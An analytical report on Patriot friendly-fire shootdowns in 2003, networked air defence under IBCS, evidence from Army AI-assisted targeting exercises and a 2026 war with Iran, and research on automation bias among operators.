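At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The interceptor hit the Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator.

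The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. One was the computer's very broad definition of an anti-radiation missile, which covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought it should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The crew's training also focused too much on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms, and it taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course.

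The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted IFF signal but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as another factor, but loading them might not have saved the Tornado, because a power failure could have stopped it from replying to either signal.

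The crew also knew little about the airspace around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with more information the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly even without an IFF reply.

US Central Command (CENTCOM) gave a simpler explanation than the board's. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that CENTCOM officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The two accounts are compatible but lead to different remedies. Repairing transponders would address one of the board's eight factors. If the crew did follow the rules, the rules allowed a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft based on a wrong label.

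### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left Patriot in automatic mode. The table shows what would then happen when the computer classified a track as a hostile missile.

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator authorises it |
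| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge there, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the order caused them to fire. According to Hawley, the director either did not know the batteries were in this mode or forgot under pressure. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

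Accounts differ on what the track was. CENTCOM's investigation concluded that operators at both batteries and the command centre had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the published summary did not explain why. Hawley says the track matched no real object and came from electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor flew to the predicted point, switched on its seeker, found no missile there and homed in on the F/A-18.

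If Hawley is right, even a perfect transponder might not have saved White, because the crews were not tracking his aircraft. Two batteries reporting the same missile would normally be good confirmation, but not if the same interference had affected both.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. The crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts they knew they were shooting at an aircraft.

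### Who should have caught the mistakes?

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The two wrongful shoot-downs were about 0.005% of those sorties but 18% of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts.

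With so many friendly flights, even a very rare fault will eventually bring down an aircraft. The board named three shortcomings: the encrypted IFF performed very poorly, air defence units did not share enough information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, proposed another remedy during the war. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, he said that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British, and that Patriot needed much more restrictive rules if it couldn't distinguish a plane from a missile. Patriot already had no general air-defence role in Iraq, and in both cases the screen showed a missile, so a ban on shooting at aircraft would not have been enough. The rules would also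 have had to restrict firing at apparent missiles, at the risk of letting a real one through.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, imposed such a restriction after the second loss. Patriot units could no longer fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to request permission, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

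Hawley agrees with the board that the Army relied too heavily on automation, but he is less confident that adding operator control will work. People are poor at watching a screen for hours and then stepping in at the right second. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the losses, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has not been following the battle must first work out what is happening, which uses up much of that minute. In Hawley's view, a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

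Hawley therefore puts most weight on expertise. Before 2003, the Army judged crews largely on whether they could carry out set drills. He wants training built around difficult cases, so that operators learn when to trust the system. The Army has since added cases like those of 2003 and teaches trainees to query the computer about its classifications. But Hawley wrote that, as of 2017, training was still too short, soldiers left the job before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

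He does not want people to approve everything either, because in a mass ballistic missile attack, operators who distrust the software could slow it down enough for missiles to get through.

### Kuwait and Bahrain in 2026

In the 2026 war with Iran, friendly fire destroyed three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March. All six crew members survived. The incident is not evidence about Patriot, because reports point to a Kuwaiti fighter rather than a ground battery. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said only that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the aircraft down by mistake. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. A May report to Congress also attributes the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air Force Times'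 *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026).

A Patriot missile was involved in an explosion that damaged homes in Bahrain on 9 March and, according to the Bahraini government, injured 32 people. Reuters' *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* reports that Washington and Bahrain at first blamed an Iranian drone, but that Bahrain later acknowledged the Patriot's involvement. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, conclude with moderate-to-high confidence that US forces operated the battery. An interceptor can harm people on the ground even if the crew identified the target correctly, so the blast alone doesn't indicate that the target was misclassified.

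### One air picture for many launchers

The Defense Science Board described a Patriot battery in 2003 as potentially "very much alone". It hoped that MEADS, a planned successor with better connections and all-round radar coverage, would solve the problem, but the Army never fielded MEADS and chose instead to connect its existing equipment through IBCS.

A traditional Patriot battery depends on its own radar and control station. With IBCS, crews work in engagement operations centres that can be some distance from the launchers, and radio relays carry data between the centres, sensors and weapons. If the enemy destroys a relay, the network is designed to send the data by another route. Williams (2026) says in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* that the software combines data from many sensors into a single air picture. Williams is technical director of the Army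 office that manages IBCS, so he is describing his own programme.

The Army's slogan for this design is "any sensor, best weapon". A radar antenna 10 metres high can detect a cruise missile flying 50 metres above flat ground only from about 42 kilometres away, because the Earth's curvature hides it beyond that distance. At 250 metres a second, the missile would reach the radar in less than three minutes. A second radar 60 kilometres closer to the enemy would detect it four minutes earlier, and IBCS can use that radar's track to prepare a launcher beside the first radar. IBCS also recommends which weapon to use, partly to save the most advanced interceptors for the targets that need them.

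In August 2020, soldiers using IBCS shot down cruise-missile and ballistic-missile targets at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in April 2023. Williams writes that the fielded system is already having strategic effects in important regions, but doesn't name the units or give test results.

Intercepts on a test range show that the sensors, network and launchers work together, but they provide little evidence of how often IBCS would mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 20,000 flights, roughly the rate in 2003, testers would need about 60,000 flights without an error. Nobody can fly that many for a test, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulations and recorded air traffic.

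### Would IBCS have prevented the 2003 losses?

A shared air picture might well have saved the Tornado. If another radar had tracked the aircraft on its way back from Iraq, the Patriot crew could have seen that the object they took for a missile had been flying like an aircraft for some time before it turned towards them.

IBCS could also help with false tracks like the one Hawley describes. Suppose one radar reports a missile, and two others that cover the same airspace each have a 95% chance of detecting a real one. The chance that both would miss it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so if neither detects it, that is strong evidence that the track is false. It is not evidence if the other two radars are pointing elsewhere. The software must therefore take into account what each radar could have detected as well as what it did detect, and the screen should show the crew how many sensors support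 a track.

| Problem in 2003 | What IBCS could change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A battery had poor links to its headquarters | Data can take several routes | Jamming or damage could still isolate the battery |
| Interference created a false track | Other radars can contradict it | Only one radar may cover the area, or several may share the fault |
| The definition of a threat was too broad | Little by itself | Every connected unit may use the same poor definition |
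| An aircraft did not answer the IFF signal | Its earlier flight path may show that it is friendly | The software may lose the track and start a new one |
| "Ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode | A clearer screen could show the effect of an order | More connected weapons mean more settings to remember |

Like NGC2's data layer, IBCS can spread a mistake. A wrong label could make a friendly aircraft a target for every suitable launcher within range, not just one battery's, and the software would choose the launcher most likely to hit it.

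The Navy had a similar failure in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US fighter from its own carrier group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the group's first sign that something was seriously wrong came when its legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on what the Navy had misidentified as an anti-ship missile. The correct label was on a screen, but the people responsible for firing still had to notice it in time.

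### From an incoming missile to its launcher

Sensors on the network can trace an incoming missile back to its launch point, as the Q-53 radar does with shells and rockets. Williams says that IBCS can pass the launch point to both defensive and offensive units for "automated engagement or rapid-human decision". He doesn't make clear whether the automated option applies only to stopping the missile or also to attacking the launch point. The Army has prototyped this link to defensive and offensive units in tests.

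The difference matters because the defenders can keep tracking the missile until they hit it, whereas a force attacking the launcher has only a calculated point on the ground. If the radar first detects the missile 60 seconds after launch and misjudges its horizontal speed by 5 metres a second, tracing the path back would put the launch point about 300 metres from the true one. The error could be larger if the missile's motor was still burning, because the software would have to assume how quickly that type accelerates.

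A false track would be worse. If such a link had existed on 2 April 2003, software could have calculated a launch point in Iraq for the missile that Hawley says never existed, and artillery might then have fired at a place where nobody had launched anything.

Forces on the attack can also send data into the network. In one of Williams's examples, a friendly aircraft detects an enemy surface-to-air missile site and reports it through IBCS so that other units can destroy it. According to the Defense Science Board, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery in 2003 because the aircrew believed the battery was an enemy missile site. If the crew had reported the battery as an enemy site through a network like IBCS, other units could have fired on it too, unless the software checked the report against known friendly positions.

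| Error | Effect in defence | Effect in attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | An interceptor may hit a friendly or civilian aircraft | A strike may hit a friendly battery or civilians |
| Wrong position | An interceptor may miss, or its seeker may find another aircraft | A strike may hit empty ground or whatever is at the wrong point |
| False track | The crew wastes an interceptor or endangers aircraft nearby | A strike hits a place from which nobody fired |

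Defenders may have to fire at an incoming missile on uncertain evidence, whereas a unit striking the launch point can often send a drone to check it first. An automatic response is therefore easier to justify against the missile than against its apparent launch point.

### Fewer people at the screens

Lozano's plan for "minimal manning" of engagement centres, reported by Defense One, is plausible for routine work. Software can follow tracks, calculate intercepts, choose a launcher, reroute data and count the remaining missiles. People would be slower at all of these tasks and make more mistakes in some.

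But the remaining work comes in bursts. Suppose one operator can supervise 20 tracks as long as the software identifies nearly all of them. If the links to other sensors fail and eight tracks become ambiguous, one operator taking 30 seconds per track needs four minutes to check them. Four operators need one minute, about as long as the Patriot crew had before firing at the Tornado. A crew sized for normal conditions could therefore be too small when the automation fails.

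The remaining operators would also need more expertise, and Hawley rejects the common belief that more automation requires less of it. To overrule a classification, an operator has to understand how the computer reached it, and a network with many sensors and weapons is harder to understand than a single battery. Operators can practise on simulators, but training designers struggle to anticipate the extreme situations in which human judgement matters most.

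IBCS offers one way to cut posts without leaving each battery short of help. Suppose four batteries each keep three operators on the night shift, 12 in all. A shared engagement centre could run all four with six operators. If the enemy attacked only one battery, six people could deal with it instead of three, but if all four came under attack at once, there would be an average of 1.5 operators per battery. A battery that lost its connection to the centre would also need its own trained crew, as the battery in Kuwait did in 2003.

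## Speed and accuracy in exercises, tests and war

Nearly all the public evidence on the Army's new targeting and fires software comes from exercises, and most of it is about speed. The table lists the best-known results apart from FIRESTORM's 20-second result. None of these results includes a count of the targets that soldiers or software misidentified.

| Exercise | Task | Result | Compared with | Who gave the figure |
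|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Dragon, by 2024 | Run a targeting cell | About 20 people | More than 2,000 people in 2003 | Researchers who interviewed those involved |
| Scarlet Dragon, by 2024 | Pass a target digitally to the shooter | Under 1 minute | 743 minutes in 2020 | The corps's deputy commander |
| Ivy Sting 1, September 2025 | Get a howitzer crew digitally ready | Under 30 seconds | AFATDS crews, who often had connection trouble | Anduril |
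| Ivy Sting 3, December 2025 | Check that a strike can go ahead | Seconds | Up to 20 minutes | The head of the division's airspace cell |
| Ivy Sting, event not named | Work through a series of targets | 15 in an hour | No figure | The Army's under secretary |
| African Lion, May 2026 | Make one decision in a strike drill | 3 minutes | Two or three hours | An officer at the exercise |

### Twenty people against two thousand

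Probasco reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven Smart System in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, matched the performance of the US targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell has a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and watched one exercise. The study doesn't define "performance", and a small cell could match a large one in speed while making more mistakes.

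The ratio of 100 to 1 probably overstates what the software saves. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, whereas the corps was working through a planned exercise. The 20 people also had help from outside the corps. At least 21 companies contributed software or services, and Probasco's team saw several company engineers working beside the soldiers. With a hypothetical 180 helpers, the saving would still be tenfold.

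The fall from 743 minutes to under one minute has a weaker baseline. Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, gave both figures at a conference in August 2024, according to Army Times. The 743-minute figure comes from the first exercise, with the inflatable tank, so the comparison shows how much the corps improved its own prototype, not how the prototype compares with a practised unit using older equipment.

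Some of the time saved in such exercises also comes from new procedures. Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024) partly credits streamlined procedures for the gains at Project Convergence Capstone 4, a large Army experiment in California. To find out what the software adds, the Army would also have to run the new procedures with the old software.

The one piece of evidence on accuracy in Probasco is that soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed them becoming less accurate, which suggests that they were checking the output. But the organisers of an exercise know where the targets are and can point out a miss, whereas soldiers in a war may never learn that a model overlooked a launcher.

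### How much attention each target gets

Army Under Secretary Mike Obadal said AI-enabled tools at Ivy Sting, the 4th Infantry Division's exercise series in Colorado, had allowed the division "to prosecute 15 different targets in one hour". *Army Speeds AI Warfighting Push as US Troops are in Active Combat*, which quotes him, doesn't report how many of the targets the division hit.

Fifteen targets an hour averages one every four minutes, but the division may have spent much longer on each. Five teams working in parallel, each taking 20 minutes per target, would also finish 15 an hour. At that pace the division could destroy many depots, but a mobile launcher that moved after ten minutes would be gone before the division could strike it.

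The Army's goal for Maven Smart System is 1,000 decisions an hour. At that rate, a 20-person cell would have 72 seconds of working time per decision, or 36 seconds per person if two people had to check every target. At Ivy Sting's rate, the same cell would have 80 minutes of working time per target, about 67 times as much.

The goal includes decisions to dismiss a target, so it is less extreme than it sounds. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 candidates are obvious mistakes that take 20 seconds each to reject. That uses 5 of the cell's 20 working hours and leaves 15 hours for the other 100 candidates, or nine minutes each. But this works only if the staff can recognise the easy cases quickly and correctly, because they will also dismiss a real launcher in 20 seconds if they take it for an obvious mistake.

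Lt. Col. Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that his team took three minutes to make a single decision during the African Lion exercise in Morocco, and that "five years ago, this might have taken two or three hours." That would be 40 to 60 times faster, but the baseline is his estimate, not a measurement. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike.

Dozens of people were working in the operations centre in Agadir. If 30 of them had followed this one engagement for three minutes, they would have given it 90 minutes of combined attention. The centre could not do that for each of 20 targets arriving at once, so the time taken for one target in a drill is a poor guide to the time each would take in a large battle.

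### What happened at Ivy Sting

According to Heininger (2025), in *'It's about lethal formations'*, the AXS software arrived at the first Ivy Sting on a Sunday night, and soldiers trained on it and used it on the live range the next day. Defence Industry Europe repeats Anduril's claim that crews using AXS were digitally ready in under 30 seconds. This is the time taken to connect, so it isn't comparable with FIRESTORM's 20 seconds, which is the time taken to process a target.

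By the second exercise, in November 2025, the division had three howitzers and a drone with target-recognition software. Lt. Col. Dana Lafarier, who commanded the artillery battalion, said on a press call that an AXS update due at the end of the month would handle every kind of fire mission a unit needs to qualify and to fight (U.S. Army, *Next Generation Command and Control*, 2025).

The division tested that prediction in December at Ivy Sting 3, where it attempted a demanding gunnery exercise. Towed howitzers had to operate on the move and take firing orders from division headquarters. The guns fired, but AXS could not calculate some missions, according to The Washington Times (2025). One soldier called the event an "admin shoot", meaning it met a formal requirement but was not realistic training. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said the software was "not quite ready"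 and that the developers were not due to deliver that part until January.

The division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives. This result is more informative than most of the published ones because it includes failures, but The Washington Times doesn't list the objectives. The two failures could be as minor as not displaying a unit's fuel level or as serious as not computing a fire mission, which could leave soldiers without support.

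At the same exercise, Maj. Walt Ange, who ran the cell that coordinates airspace and fires, said the division had gone "from minutes to, right now, seconds" in checking that the airspace, the troops on the ground and the weapon are all ready for a strike. The check used to take up to 20 minutes. Seven months later the same division reportedly still needed up to five minutes to resolve airspace conflicts. The two claims can both be true if the first was about simple shots on a quiet range and the second about crowded airspace.

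### Training on the test

The accuracy of target recognition at Ivy Sting 2 is even harder to judge. A drone filmed the range, the software identified a tank, and that detection started the fire mission. Ellis said the team had spent the previous week training the models to recognise the "hulks", old vehicles the artillery uses for target practice, as tanks.

The exercise therefore showed that a detection could be passed from the drone to the gun. It was a poor test of whether the model could find an enemy tank, because the model had already learned what the targets on that range looked like and could have done well without being able to recognise tanks elsewhere.

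The choice of training pictures could also cause errors in combat. In Ukraine, earlier Maven models had difficulty with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A model that has learned to label wrecks as tanks could make the opposite mistake and nominate vehicles that another unit had already destroyed. These would look like new targets unless someone had recorded the earlier strikes.

Ellis said the AI performed well on single targets and that later tests would include several at once, ExecutiveGov reports. Even a perfect score in a small test would be weak evidence of accuracy. If a model finds all 20 tanks in a trial, testers can be 95% confident only that it would find more than about 86% of similar tanks in similar conditions. The trial would not measure false alarms unless the range also contained lorries, tractors and decoys.

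A better test would use vehicles and places that the developers had never seen. Testers would record every miss and false alarm, then repeat the trial in another season. Maven's models reportedly did much worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, so a result from dry Colorado grassland may not hold in a Pacific jungle, where the Army also plans to fight.

### Jamming and broken links

The division began adding interference in early 2026. During Ivy Sting 4, a cavalry squadron lost its connection to the division's cloud and had to find a simulated jammer without the help of a satellite feed. Its commander, Lt. Col. Shawn Scott, told Defense One (*Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype*, 2026) that his soldiers could still follow the battle on their own network. They eliminated the jammer with mortars, and their data then synced automatically with the division's.

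The result supports keeping local copies of important data. But an enemy could use several jammers and switch them on and off, so that some reports still arrive. The map may then look normal while half the units on it are in the wrong place, whereas a soldier who has lost the network completely knows that the map is out of date. The division planned a harder test for May, in which a "red team" playing the enemy would attack the network without warning.

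Unreliable links can make a mission take much longer, even if the software is just as fast. Suppose a fire mission has ten digital steps and takes three minutes if they all work. If any step fails, soldiers finish the mission by voice radio, and the whole mission takes 20 minutes.

| Chance that each step works | Missions with no failed step | Average time per mission |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 3.2 minutes |
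| 99% | 90% | 4.6 minutes |
| 95% | 60% | 9.8 minutes |
| 90% | 35% | 14.1 minutes |

If a demonstration's results included only successful missions, the time in every row would be three minutes. Soldiers who rarely practise the voice procedure would also need more than 20 minutes when they have to use it.

The Army compared one battalion with and without the new network at Project Convergence Capstone 5 in 2025. Brig. Gen. Michael Kaloostian, who led the Army's NGC2 team, told Army Times that the battalion had "a decisive advantage" over an opposing force using traditional communications. When the organisers switched off the new tools, the two sides were roughly equal.

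This is stronger evidence than a comparison with how long something took five years ago, because the same soldiers fought with and without the new system. But the evidence comes from one battalion, and Kaloostian gave no scores. A unit that has reorganised around a new system may also fight worse without it than a unit that never had it. And because the comparison was between whole networks, better radios or maps could explain the advantage instead of AI.

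### Capstone 6

Project Convergence Capstone 6, in July 2026, was a more demanding test, with more than 9,700 participants and an opposing force that had more freedom to act than in earlier experiments. Col. Shaun Conlin, one of the organisers, says in the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* that the earlier experiments were "strictly controlled", so the Army sometimes could not tell whether a system such as NGC2 would withstand combat. The same limitation would apply to results from the early Ivy Stings.

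Drew Lawrence, who watched the exercise for four days, reports mixed results in DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Soldiers generally liked the live map of friendly positions and some of the AI-backed applications. But they said equipment overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications did not show all the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

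Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 and that others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. The whiteboards were a sensible precaution, but keeping a second map adds work. The Army would need to count the time soldiers spend on the backup before claiming that the software had reduced their workload.

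At Capstone 6, more than 100 assessors collected data, and a simulation team added computer-generated friendly and enemy units. Messages from these simulated units loaded the network with far more traffic than the soldiers at Fort Irwin could have produced. The team hopes to add a fuller model of "non-kinetic effects", which include jamming and cyberattacks, by the next experiment, according to *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026). The Capstone 6 simulation was therefore probably a better test of heavy traffic than of hostile interference.

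The U.S. Army announced at the end of the exercise that NGC2 had been shown to shorten the kill chain and let soldiers engage more targets in less time, but it gave no times or target counts. The Army's account of Lightning Surge 2 also contains no measurements, though Bailey describes complete digital fire missions from sensor to gun and a photo caption claims a dramatically shorter timeline. Lockheed Martin claims only that the firing took place "in real time" (ASDNews' *LM Team's NGC2 Prototype Enables Live Fires Execution* (2026)).

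### The security memo

The harshest published assessment of NGC2 is an internal Army memo of 5 September 2025. In it, Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" and that an enemy could probably enter it and stay there undetected. Breaking Defense first reported the memo, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) carries Reuters' account of it.

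Chiulli found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what users did. The system also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Not all such weaknesses would let an attacker in, but the Army could not know which would until someone had examined them.

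An intruder who could edit a target's coordinates as well as read them could make artillery fire at the wrong place. Without a log, investigators might be unable to find out who had changed the coordinates, or whether the cause was an attack, a typing mistake or a faulty sensor. Maven Smart System could already restrict access to data by a user's role and clearance, according to Probasco.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems. A Palantir spokesperson said nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform, which could be true even if the applications running beside it had many. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for ranking and reducing security problems. By early October he said the Army had addressed them, according to Collins (2025).

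The 4th Infantry Division fired its first howitzer round with the prototype ten days after the date of the memo. Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor later told Army Times that the Army had "rapidly burned down those risks to an acceptable level" after the first Ivy Sting. He didn't say which weaknesses remained or who had decided what was acceptable.

The Army has since said that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews, and that Army Cyber Command has tested the system's defences for the past year, Axios reports. In one test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and isolated it automatically. This addresses the concern in the memo that the Army could not see what was happening inside the system, but one detection doesn't show how many intrusions the monitor would miss. The monitor could also isolate a harmless application when troops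 need it, and if that application were AXS, the guns would lose their firing data.

Joe Welch, who leads the NGC2 effort, said in November 2025 that the Army was also approving new software faster, in days instead of nearly a year. Automated scans can explain part of that gain, and fixing a known weakness quickly is safer than leaving it open for months. But scans mostly find known kinds of mistakes, so an application could pass and still send a drone's old position as if it were new.

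### Missing accuracy data

The Army and its suppliers produced nearly all of these results. The Pentagon's test office is independent of both, but the Army and department-wide chapters of its 2025 report do not cover Maven Smart System or TITAN.

Unpublished measurements of the errors may exist. A company called MORSE tested Maven Smart System continuously during Scarlet Dragon, according to Probasco. The assessors at Capstone 6 also collected numerical data. The Army may have good reasons to keep some results secret, since an enemy who knew that a model failed on snow-covered launchers would hide launchers in snow. It could still publish how many targets each test contained, who scored the results and whether the developers had seen the test site beforehand.

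For now, outsiders can be fairly confident that the software speeds up data transfer and routine coordination, because many units using different tools have reported it. They have much less reason to be confident that faster targeting is as accurate as slower targeting. Soldiers can easily see that a message arrived in seconds, but someone has to go and look at the target to find out whether it was correct.

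### The 2026 war with Iran

The war with Iran was the largest test so far of AI in American targeting. On 11 March 2026 Adm. Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that people would always make the final decision on "what to shoot and what not to shoot". He added that advanced AI tools could cut processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. A video of his update that day gave the number of targets struck as 5,500, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

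By Cameron Stanley's count, Maven helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day, or about 14 an hour. The Ivy Sting figure is close, at 15 an hour, but it covers one division for one hour, while a whole joint force sustained the Maven rate for more than five weeks.

"Helped" could mean anything from finding a target that analysts had missed to displaying one they had known about for years. CSET cites media reports for the statement that Maven Smart System was a key part of the fast targeting process. Cooper's and Stanley's remarks establish that US forces used AI tools in the campaign, but not how many of the 13,000 targets a model detected or how much longer the strikes would have taken without it.

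The number of strikes is also a poor measure of how fast people made decisions. Commanders can choose fixed targets such as air bases long before a war. If they had, hypothetically, chosen 8,000 of the 13,000 in advance, they would have selected the other 5,000 at a rate of one every 11 minutes. Staff could also have worked on many of those at once.

Even a 1% error rate across the 13,000 targets would mean that US forces struck 130 wrong ones. Faster targeting can increase the number of mistakes even if each decision becomes more reliable. A force that strikes 50 targets a day with a 2% error rate makes one mistake a day, but at 342 targets a day and a 1% error rate, it makes more than three.

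### The Army's part in the campaign

The 13,000 targets include those struck by other services, so the figure does not measure Army fires alone. The best-documented Army contribution is the Precision Strike Missile, which the Army first used in combat against Iran. A Navy Tomahawk and an Army missile might both be aimed at targets on the same Maven display, but different crews would prepare and launch them.

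The campaign is even weaker evidence for AXS and NGC2. During Stanley's 38 days of strikes, two divisions were still trying out NGC2 as a prototype in Colorado and Hawaii. Neither success in Iran nor a wrongly chosen target there would therefore show whether those programs work in war.

| Topic | What officials or reports have confirmed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI in targeting | US forces used AI tools, including Maven | Which targets a model found or ranked |
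| Army missiles | The Army fired the Precision Strike Missile | Whether AI contributed to the choice of its targets |
| Human decisions | Cooper said that people made the final decisions | How long they had and what information they saw |
| Speed | 13,000 targets in 38 days | How much of the speed came from AI |

Cooper's assurance about human decisions describes how the system is supposed to work, and it would be true no matter how briefly a person looked at each target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a similar assurance to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April, but would not say directly whether it would always hold, according to CBS News.

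The same caution applies to strikes that harmed civilians, such as the one on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The use of Maven in the campaign does not show that AI selected the school, and a person's approval of the strike would not rule that out. Investigators would need to establish which service fired, which weapon it used and where the target came from. They would also need the date of the last image, who checked it and a record of what that person saw on the screen.

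The answers would point to different failures. If an old database still listed a building as military, people working by hand could have made the same mistake. If analysts had a recent image that showed children but only a minute to examine the target, the pace of the work would be a more likely cause. A wrong label from a recognition model would be the clearest case of an AI error, but investigators would still have to ask why the person who approved the strike had accepted the label.

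## How people judge machine recommendations under time pressure

People who check a machine's recommendations can show automation bias, relying on the machine more than its reliability warrants, or algorithm aversion, rejecting its advice even when the evidence favours following it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that existing research suggests time pressure makes automation bias more likely.

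Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made this error when they believed the symbol on their screen that marked it as a missile. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which information arrives so fast that leaders assume the machine has already vetted it.

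An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no prompt. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem in targeting, in which software filters out the alternatives and shows a commander one "best" target. The commander then cannot weigh the other options. In the invented region with 100 rocket launchers, the model missed 10, so a staff that checked every nomination perfectly would still miss those 10.

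Algorithm aversion often follows a visible failure. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more once it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time and a crew working without it is right 80% of the time. If the crew switches the classifier off after one bad mistake, errors rise from 5 to 20 in every 100 tracks.

The opposite of the Tornado case happened in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement.

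### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether future officers are more prone to these faults than other people. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course at West Point, the Army's officer academy, and 236 completed the survey for a small course bonus. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey in nine countries.

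Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds without a time limit, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. They then usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They also made the advice right or wrong at random.

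The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
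| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of those rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

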